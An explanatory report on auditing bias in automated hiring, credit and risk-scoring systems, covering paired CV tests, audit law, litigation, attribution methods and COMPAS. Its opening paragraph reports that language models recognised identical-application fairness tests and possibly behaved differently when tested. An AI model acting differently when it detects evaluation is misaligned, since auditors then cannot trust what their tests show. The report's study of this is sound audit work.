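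Models may also recognise the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran submitted one application under four names, the models ranked all four candidates equal every time. When asked about the request's purpose, they called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby, so the ties do not prove that the models were hiding a preference. Still, auditors cannot detect a preference with a test that always ends in a tie. Mixing stronger and weaker applications in each list removed the ties, and the models then volunteered only 2% of the time that they were being tested.

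### A penalty that rankings would hide

Employers often rank candidates against a job description using software called an applicant tracking system. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing firm ManpowerGroup, automated the paired design for these systems in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. Language models wrote 100 CVs without signals of identity and nine altered versions of each. An embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers that software can compare, then ranked the CVs for five jobs. The audit applied nine measures to the neutral CVs and to each of the nine altered sets. Of the 90 results, 86 passed, four needed investigation and none failed. Three of the four concerned the general quality of the ranking, including one for the neutral CVs.

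Most of these passes were easy to get because the system ranked each version only against the same version of other CVs. CVs that signalled an older woman with a disability, for example, competed only with one another. If a model deducted 0.10 from the score of every such CV, their order would not change and the same ten candidates would stay in the top ten. The paper's impact ratio (the share of the top ten who keep their places) would be 1.0. In a real applicant pool, many of these candidates would lose their places to other people.

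Only one of the nine measures, the average change in score, could detect a uniform penalty. On average, the altered CVs scored 0.001 to 0.007 higher than the neutral ones on a scale from 0 to 1. But before scoring, a language model had condensed each CV into fields such as role, skills and education. There was no field for name, age or disability, so much of the altered text may never have reached the embedding model. This filtering would be a safeguard in a hiring system that used it, but it makes the result a poor guide to systems that read the whole CV.

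The altered CVs are also hard to interpret because each version changes at least two signals at once. The version with the largest shift signalled a woman, an older person and a disability, so the audit cannot show which of these moved the score. Other versions added fluency in English or Arabic, which an employer might reasonably value. Yashwant and colleagues propose checking that the alterations left qualifications intact by measuring how much the ranking model's score changes, but they use the same measure to detect bias. If a CV's score fell, the check could not distinguish a damaged CV from a biased model. They present the results as a worked example from a single run and make no claim about any deployed product.

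### What a changed name leaves out

A first name can suggest social class and decade of birth as well as race and sex, so a gap between "Emily" and "Lakisha" may partly reflect class or age. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their design cannot separate class from race. Scores can also vary erratically between individual names. In the Indian part of the study by Roy and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B scored the same weakened IT CV 55 under the name "Pooja Nadar" and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy". The surname Nadar belongs to a category of historically disadvantaged castes and tribes. Other pairs differed in the opposite direction, and across all the surnames, scores were not significantly associated with caste. An auditor who relied on a single pair of names could therefore have reported bias in either direction.

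Swaps can also produce unrealistic CVs. Few real CVs mention a men's chess club. If the auditor changes a man's name to "Emily" on a CV that lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, the model receives contradictory signals of sex and perhaps of race. Changing the college as well makes the CV coherent, but one college may be more selective than the other.

If the auditor leaves the college out of the test, the audit misses any bias that runs through it, a limit that Barach (2026) states in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*. Barach's method resets a person's protected characteristics and listed proxies to the values of the advantaged group and scores the person again, which takes two queries per decision. Applying the corrected decisions substantially narrowed the gap in selection rates but did not close it, because features that Barach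 had classed as merit still carried information about the protected groups.

A hiring system that appears unbiased in one setting may show bias in another. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that instructions against bias worked in simple hiring prompts but failed once the prompts contained realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to be highly selective. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, so their null results don't rule out similar bias in a deployed system.

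Detecting small effects requires large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the interview rate from 30% to 29%, an auditor who compares separate groups needs about 32,600 people in each. An auditor who compares two versions of each application, with only the applicant's group swapped, needs only about 2,400 pairs if 2% of applicants lose an interview after the swap and 1% gain one. Auditors can't pair applicants this way when they compare real selection rates, so they need the larger samples, which are even harder to get when they divide applicants by race and sex together.

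### Finding the cause

An auditor can measure a gap without knowing its cause. A low selection rate for women could result from the system penalising the word "women's" or career breaks, from differences in experience, or from who applied. Swapping only the name on an application narrows down the cause, but a name can signal both race and class, and the swap can't show which one affected the result. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who can only submit inputs and read outputs will miss failures and struggle to explain the ones they find. With access to a model's weights, auditors could use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, examine internal activations, and retrain the model to see what it has learned. The paper also calls for access to training data and documentation, which could help a hiring auditor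 find where an association came from.

Changing the gender on one woman's application can show whether gender affected her result. Access to the model's weights matters more to an auditor who wants to show that the model is unbiased or understand how a signal affects its decisions.

With access to the models' internals, Karvonen and Marks found directions in the activations that correlated with race and gender, then neutralised those directions while the model evaluated candidates. The gaps usually fell below 1% and always below 2.5%. Neutralising a direction changes the model's computation, so it gives stronger evidence of how a name affects the decision than an attribution, which only assigns credit. If a gap disappears when the auditor neutralises the direction for race, the name probably affected the decision through information in that direction. But the direction might also carry information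 about class, because Karvonen and Marks identified it by correlation. The method also requires the model's weights, which vendors of commercial models rarely give to outsiders.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using an automated tool to make or substantially assist hiring and promotion decisions unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor must report selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and the employer must publish a summary. The law sets no passing mark and doesn't require paired tests or explanations of individual decisions.

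For tools that produce scores, the audit replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of everyone assessed. This can hide a disparity among the highest scorers. If half of the men and half of the women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.0, even if the employer interviews only the top 5% and men hold nine of every ten places in it.

Enforcement has been weak. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). *Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The others did not necessarily break the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide that their software falls outside it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency responsible for enforcement. The agency had found one case of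 non-compliance among 32 companies, but the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

### Mobley v. Workday

Local Law 144 does not cover age, which is central to the leading US case on hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 rejections from employers that used its tools. According to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the judge rejected claims of intentional discrimination but let the case proceed on disparate impact. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to sue together. In the order, reproduced in Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the court described the critical issue as "whether that system has a disparate impact on applicants over forty".

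The plaintiffs therefore need to know whom the software scored, how old those people were and what happened to them. All of this has been hard to get. In January 2026 they told the court that Workday's production of documents and data had been late or incomplete, as Justia's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026) records. In September they asked the court to certify wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. On November 10 Workday opposed that request and asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments:

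- There is no evidence that the software scored most of the people who joined.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data that the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include it, and gave no opinion on causation.
- Plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

These are one side's claims, and the court will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. The last argument is weaker than it sounds, because most applicants would report rejection or silence whether or not a feature disadvantaged them. In 2024, applicants sent more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software, and employers made about 27 million offers, or roughly one for every 13 applications. Comparing selection rates by age at the two sets of employers would be a much better test, though employers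 that switch on a feature may differ in other ways.

Workday also argues that recruiters, not its software, decide whom to reject. This matters for liability, but the scores may still do harm. Roy and colleagues cite experiments in which biased recommendations from a language model changed the decisions of the people reviewing them.

### Choosing which words to vary

An attribution cannot supply missing ages or show whom the software scored, but it could help with the narrower problem of choosing which CV details to test. Mobley's CV lists Morehouse College, which the plaintiffs say could have signalled his race. An auditor with access to the model could compute attributions for a sample of CVs, pick out words with high attributions that are more common in one group's CVs, and then swap those words. This might reveal a college, a sports club or a graduation year that was not on the auditor's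 original list.

Using gradients to choose which words to test can save considerable work. Testing a 400-word CV one word at a time takes 400 altered copies, and someone has to think of a suitable replacement for each word. A gradient ranks all the words in one backward pass, and swapping the top 20 takes 20 copies. Because the swap provides the evidence, a high score for a harmless word only wastes a query. A low score for a biased word is more serious, since the auditor may never test it. Testing some randomly chosen words too would indicate how often that happens. Whatever the scores, the auditor should also test dialect and other signals that are spread across a whole CV.

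Attributions are a much worse guide to which applicants the bias affected. Using census data in place of hiring records, Barach ranked decisions by the share of total attribution that fell on protected features. This ranking did worse than chance at finding decisions that changed when those features were reset (AUROC 0.265), because the share doesn't reflect how close an applicant is to the cut-off. Ranking by how much the reset changed the score reached 0.963, but a high figure was almost guaranteed because the same reset defines which decisions count as changed.

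## What can attributions contribute in lending and criminal justice?

Lenders in the United States must explain rejections to applicants, while employers generally do not have to. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons or notice of the right to ask for them. A lender that scores applicants with a complex model needs a way to find those reasons, and attribution methods are the obvious candidates. Attributions therefore have a routine legal use in credit, but that use is to inform rejected applicants, not to test for bias.

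### Reasons for a refusal

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB's) official commentary on the duty, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if its connection with repayment is unclear, as with the age of the applicant's car. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is enough. The CFPB considers giving more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant.

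The commentary accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. These are two different baselines, and they can give different answers. Suppose a lender adds up points for three factors and approves anyone with 100 or more. (The figures are hypothetical.)

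| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 38 | 50 |
| Existing debt | 20 | 35 | 36 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 30 | 32 |
| Total | 75 | 103 | 118 |

The applicant lost the most points on existing debt (15) compared with people who just passed, but on payment history (20) compared with everyone. The lender could list either reason first and still comply. Because the score is a simple sum, these shortfalls are also her SHAP scores with the signs reversed, if the comparison group is used as the baseline. A neural network doesn't assign separate points to each factor, so the lender needs an attribution method to produce an equivalent breakdown.

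Blattner and Spiess (2023) explain in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* that the lender then maps the features that drove the prediction to "reason codes", short standard phrases such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". Lenders often group related features first, even with simple models. With a complex model, this step can compress information about hundreds of features into four phrases. They add that the CFPB has told lenders to validate any method that only approximates the model, but has not specified how to do so. A later CFPB circular (2023) repeated that the reasons must accurately describe the factors used.

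### An accurate reason can hide unequal treatment

Identifying discrimination requires comparing how people are treated, but a refusal notice covers only one applicant. Suppose a lender refuses a Black applicant because of a short credit history, but overlooks equally short histories when white applicants ask for reconsideration. "Length of credit history" is an accurate reason for the refusal, and the lender would send the same notice if it treated everyone alike.

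Because a notice lists only a limited number of reasons, a proxy for race might rank sixth for every Black applicant and never appear, yet still lower all of their scores. If it does appear, it will be under its own name. An applicant who reads "length of residence" can't tell whether the lender's model uses it as a sign of stability, as a stand-in for age or national origin, or both.

Still, an auditor with access to the model can check a specific reason. If a lender cites existing debt, the auditor can resubmit the application with less debt and see whether the score improves. The auditor can then run a counterfactual swap, a test that the notice doesn't include.

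### The FinRegLab study

Blattner and Spiess, then both at Stanford, worked with the nonprofit FinRegLab to test whether commercial explanation tools identify the right features. The project's funders included JPMorgan Chase and Mastercard's Center for Inclusive Growth. The credit bureau data covered more than 600,000 people who applied for credit cards in 2011 and 2012. The researchers trained four models to predict default, ranging from a logistic regression on a small set of features to a neural network with 652 features.

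They took 3,000 applicants whose predicted probability of default was above 10%, and treated them as refused. Five companies and four open-source tools then named four features that had driven each refusal. Since nobody knew the correct answers, the researchers used two indirect tests:

- **Neighbours:** find another applicant with nearly the same values on the four features, and check whether the model would refuse that person too. If it would approve many of these neighbours, something else must have mattered.
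- **Improvement:** change the four features in the applicant's favour, and check whether the predicted probability of default falls below 10%.

The table shows average results for tools that picked the features with the largest positive SHAP scores (those that raised predicted risk most), tools based on LIME, and features picked at random.

| | Complex models: neighbours approved | Complex models: applicants approved after improvement | Logistic regression: neighbours approved | Logistic regression: applicants approved after improvement |
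|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest positive scores | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Random features | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

LIME was barely better than chance on the complex models. It did much better on logistic regression, probably because LIME itself fits a linear model. On the complex models, tools that ranked features by absolute SHAP score also did worse than tools that kept the sign. This makes sense for this task because a feature that strongly helped the applicant has a large absolute score but cannot be a reason for refusing her. In the hate speech tests by Wang and colleagues, though, discarding the sign usually helped.

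The neighbour test is weak evidence for a bias audit. Suppose a model refuses people with high card balances, but a tool names credit utilisation (the share of the limit in use) instead. Neighbours with the same utilisation will mostly have high balances too, so the model will refuse them and the tool will pass. A tool could also pass if it confused a proxy with the feature it stands in for. The improvement test is stricter because it leaves the correlated features unchanged. In that test, the features with the largest positive SHAP scores had more effect than the features most correlated with them on every complex model, while LIME's choices did so in only 56% of cases.

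Even with the best tool, changing the four features it identified reversed only 15% of refusals by the complex models. These models use hundreds of features, so each one contributes little. An applicant who fixed everything on the notice would therefore usually be refused again, unless related features improved at the same time.

### Do the tools agree?

An applicant refused under one of the complex models might get different reasons from different tools. On average, two SHAP-based tools had only 1.3 of the four features in common for these models, compared with 2.4 for the logistic regression. The overlap on complex models was 1.8 among the more accurate tools, which used the largest positive scores.

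Blattner and Spiess found that most of the disagreement between the accurate tools disappeared once they grouped related features. One tool might name mortgage payments 30 days late and another might name payments 60 days late, but both would appear on a notice as "mortgage delinquency". This is reassuring for telling applicants why they were refused. It is less useful to an auditor who suspects one column, because grouping merges that column with related ones. Agreement between tools also doesn't establish that they are accurate, as tests by Xie and Al-Moubayed showed for a language model.

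### From explaining a gap to reducing it

The study also used the tools to identify which features accounted for the gap in predictions between non-Hispanic white applicants and a group of Black and Hispanic applicants. The researchers had to infer race and ethnicity from surnames and addresses, so some people were in the wrong group. For some tools, the gap shrank considerably when the researchers gave both groups the same distribution of the identified features. The features identified by other tools did no better than random or closely correlated ones.

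Knowing which features contributed to a disparity was a poor guide to removing it. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a workshop paper from the same project, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) compared ways of building a less discriminatory model. Two of these approaches dropped the features that the tools had identified as sources of the disparity. The resulting models were not significantly fairer, and they were significantly worse at predicting default.

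One likely reason is that a retrained model can switch to proxies, as in the removal tests, and a credit file contains many of them. A fixed model can't adjust in this way when a feature is equalised, so the feature can explain a large part of the gap in that test but make little difference when the model is retrained.

Automated searches worked better. The research team's own method added a penalty to the training loss for the gap between the groups' average scores, whereas Wang and colleagues penalised attributions in toxicity classifiers. Raising the penalty's weight step by step produces a range of models, so a lender can choose how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap. Another tool tried many combinations of features and settings without using race in its search, and a separate team compared the resulting models for accuracy and fairness. The automated methods also remained effective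 on new data, though no single one was best for every model and measure.

A lender can run any of these searches without attributions, because it judges each candidate by its outputs, using accuracy and measures such as the impact ratio. Blattner and colleagues did not test every way of acting on an explanation, and someone who understood the features might do better than a rule that drops the worst few. But their results are evidence against the assumption that a lender must explain a disparity before reducing it.

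### What US law now requires of lenders

The "effects test", Regulation B's version of disparate impact, gave lenders a legal reason to search for fairer models. Under that test, a lender could defend a practice only if the practice met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not reasonably meet as well. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published a rule that removed the test, effective July 21. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the agency adopted the rule as proposed after about 64,500 comments, most of which opposed it.

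The National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the CFPB's change to Regulation B, quotes the new wording in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026). Neutral criteria now break the rule only if they work as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic. The duty to give reasons for a refusal is unchanged.

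An attribution is poor evidence of that kind of intention. It can help to show that a model relied on a postcode, but not why a developer included it. Emails, design documents and records of rejected alternatives are more likely to show the reason. If a lender's own attribution reports repeatedly flagged a proxy and the lender kept it, the reports would suggest that the lender knew about it, although knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it.

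The rule does not end claims about effects. NCLC notes that the Fair Housing Act still covers mortgages and other home loans, and that the Supreme Court upheld disparate impact claims under that act in 2015. Several states also have their own laws, which can cover credit cards and car loans, but these are being challenged too. In *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, Romero (2026) reports that the lenders' association argues the state's rule pushes its members towards race-conscious choices. That objection is stronger against searches that use race in training than against those that use it only to compare finished models.

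The federal rule is being challenged in court. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, D.C., to overturn it, and on October 29 the National Urban League and an association of community development groups filed a second suit in Massachusetts (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) calls it unclear whether they will accept the reading behind this rule. For now, the tests a lender faces differ between mortgages and credit cards, and from state to state.

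### When a language model writes the explanation

Few applicants can interpret SHAP scores, so some researchers propose using language models to explain them in plain prose. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested whether these explanations are equally good for different groups. They trained models on four datasets, covering credit, employment, school performance and law school admission, and left out protected characteristics such as sex, age and race. From each dataset, they selected 100 people with unfavourable predictions and gave five language models each person's details and three highest SHAP scores. Each language model then wrote an explanation of up to 250 words for each person.

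In one version of the test, the prompt included the person's protected characteristics and stated that the predictive model had not used them. On average, the narratives mentioned only 1.1% to 6.8% of these characteristics, depending on the language model. Outside the school dataset, 45 of the 46 mentions were disclaimers that the characteristics had played no part.

In those disclaimers, the language models were only repeating the prompt, and they had no way to test the claim. It was true only in the sense that the columns were missing. In the law school data, one narrative for an applicant included the sentence "your gender and race played no role in this decision". The predictive model could still have used proxies for race, and the narrative would have read the same.

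The disclaimers about race also left less room for information about the applicant's own case. Because the narratives had a word limit, those with a disclaimer discussed 10.7% of the applicant's less important features, compared with 23.6% for those without. This affected non-white applicants more, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 added disclaimers for 38% of non-white law school applicants and 12% of white ones. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white and changed nothing else, the 38% fell to 10%.

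In the school dataset, some narratives contained the opposite error. Three language models cited a student's health as a reason for the prediction, although the prompt stated that the predictive model had not used it.

A more common error was to reverse the direction of a feature's effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the correct direction 98.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for the small model GPT-4o-mini. In the employment data, one to five years of work experience counted in an employee's favour in every relevant case, but GPT-4o-mini presented it as a drawback in 37 of 39 narratives, apparently relying on the assumption that more experience is better. More women than men had that amount of experience, so the direction of the most important feature was correct for 37% of women and 70% of men. Hiding the protected characteristics would not prevent this, since the error came from the experience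 column.

Only the two most faithful language models, working without the protected characteristics, produced no significant differences between groups. With 100 people per dataset, the study could have missed small differences. The researchers also measured faithfulness by comparing each narrative with the SHAP scores, not with the predictive model. If SHAP gives sex or a proxy a misleading score, a narrative that reports the score accurately will repeat the mistake.

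### COMPAS: three claims about one score

The best-known dispute about bias in a risk score concerns COMPAS, which US courts have used in decisions about bail and sentencing. Its developer, Northpointe (later renamed Equivant), keeps the formula secret. COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending, using their criminal records and a questionnaire with no question about race.

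In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of risk scores from Broward County, Florida. ProPublica checked which defendants faced new charges within two years, and counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction that a defendant would reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate: scored 5 or more, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
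| False negative rate: scored below 5, among those who did reoffend | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those who scored 5 or more | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the second and third rows. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely to have received a high score. Northpointe's reply relied on comparisons like the one in the last row. A high score was followed by a new offence about equally often for both groups, so a judge could read it the same way regardless of the defendant's race. This property is usually called predictive parity. Calibration is closely related, but requires the rates of new offences to match at every level of the score.

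Both sides were right about the numbers. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that the rows of the table are tied together:

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \cdot (1-FNR)$$

Here $p$ is the share of the group who reoffend, $PPV$ is the share of high scorers who reoffend, and $FPR$ and $FNR$ are the false positive and false negative rates. Suppose $PPV$ were 61% and $FNR$ were 35% for both groups. With the reoffending rates in the table, the false positive rate would still be 44% for Black defendants and 27% for white defendants. A score can equalise all three measures only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect. Which measure should be left unequal depends on what the courts owe defendants, and explaining the formula would not settle that.

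ProPublica's third claim was about how COMPAS works. Its reporters fitted a logistic regression to predict who received a higher score, using race, age, sex, criminal record and later offences. They reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than otherwise similar white defendants. The regression is a surrogate model, meaning a simple model fitted to the outputs of another, in this case one that nobody outside the company can inspect. LIME explains single predictions in much the same way. Anyone who reads the coefficient for race as evidence that COMPAS depends on race is using the coefficient as an attribution.

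Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker disputed that inference in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), arguing that ProPublica's regression had misrepresented the role of age. The regression sorted defendants into three broad age bands, but COMPAS scores fall with age along a curve. When Rudin and her co-authors estimated the curve and subtracted it from the scores, adding race hardly improved their predictions of the remainder.

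To see how the mistake can arise, suppose a score is 45 minus the defendant's age. Suppose also that, among defendants aged 25 to 45, the Black defendants are 30 years old on average and the white defendants 36, so their average scores are 15 and 9. A surrogate that uses only the age band and the defendant's race will attribute 6 points to race. It predicts the average scores correctly, but it is unfaithful because changing the defendant's race would not change the score.

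Rudin and her co-authors did not prove that COMPAS is free of racial bias. They lacked most of the questionnaire answers, some of which may act as proxies for race. Their criticism also doesn't affect the error rates, which ProPublica computed from scores and later charges without assuming anything about the formula. Those rates describe how COMPAS behaved even if ProPublica's regression was wrong. However, new charges are an imperfect record of new crimes. If the police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, some of the "correct" predictions in the table reflect policing.

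An auditor with access to the real COMPAS formula could use attributions to work out how much of the gap in scores comes from age, prior arrests or particular questions. That would help a court decide whether each of those is an acceptable source of the gap. Researchers often train their own model on the Broward County data and explain that instead, but the resulting attributions describe the researchers' model and may be quite wrong about COMPAS.

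Defendants have had little success obtaining the formula. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, even though the defendant could not examine how his scores were calculated. The court required written warnings with the scores, including one that studies had questioned how they treat minority defendants. A judge who reads that warning learns that a group disparity may exist, but not whether it affected the defendant.

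### The European right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, entitles individuals to more information. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI, including credit scoring, employment, education and some tools that assess the risk of reoffending. Van den Bulck and colleagues explain that Article 86 entitles a person affected by a decision based on such a system to a "clear and meaningful explanation" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

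The article does not prescribe a method, so an organisation might offer SHAP scores, a narrative or a list of reasons. It also does not address whether explanations are equally good for different groups, which Van den Bulck and colleagues regard as a gap. Like the American notice, the explanation concerns one person's case and comes from the organisation that made the decision. Popoola and Sheppard warn in their survey that a party that supplies its own explanations can make a discriminatory model look harmless. An auditor therefore needs access to the model or its outputs to check the explanations.

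Most of the Act's rules for Annex III systems were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for those systems until December 2027 at the latest. Anyone who wants to rely on Article 86 will need to check whether the postponement became law, and whether it covers the right to an explanation or only the duties of those who build and use the systems.
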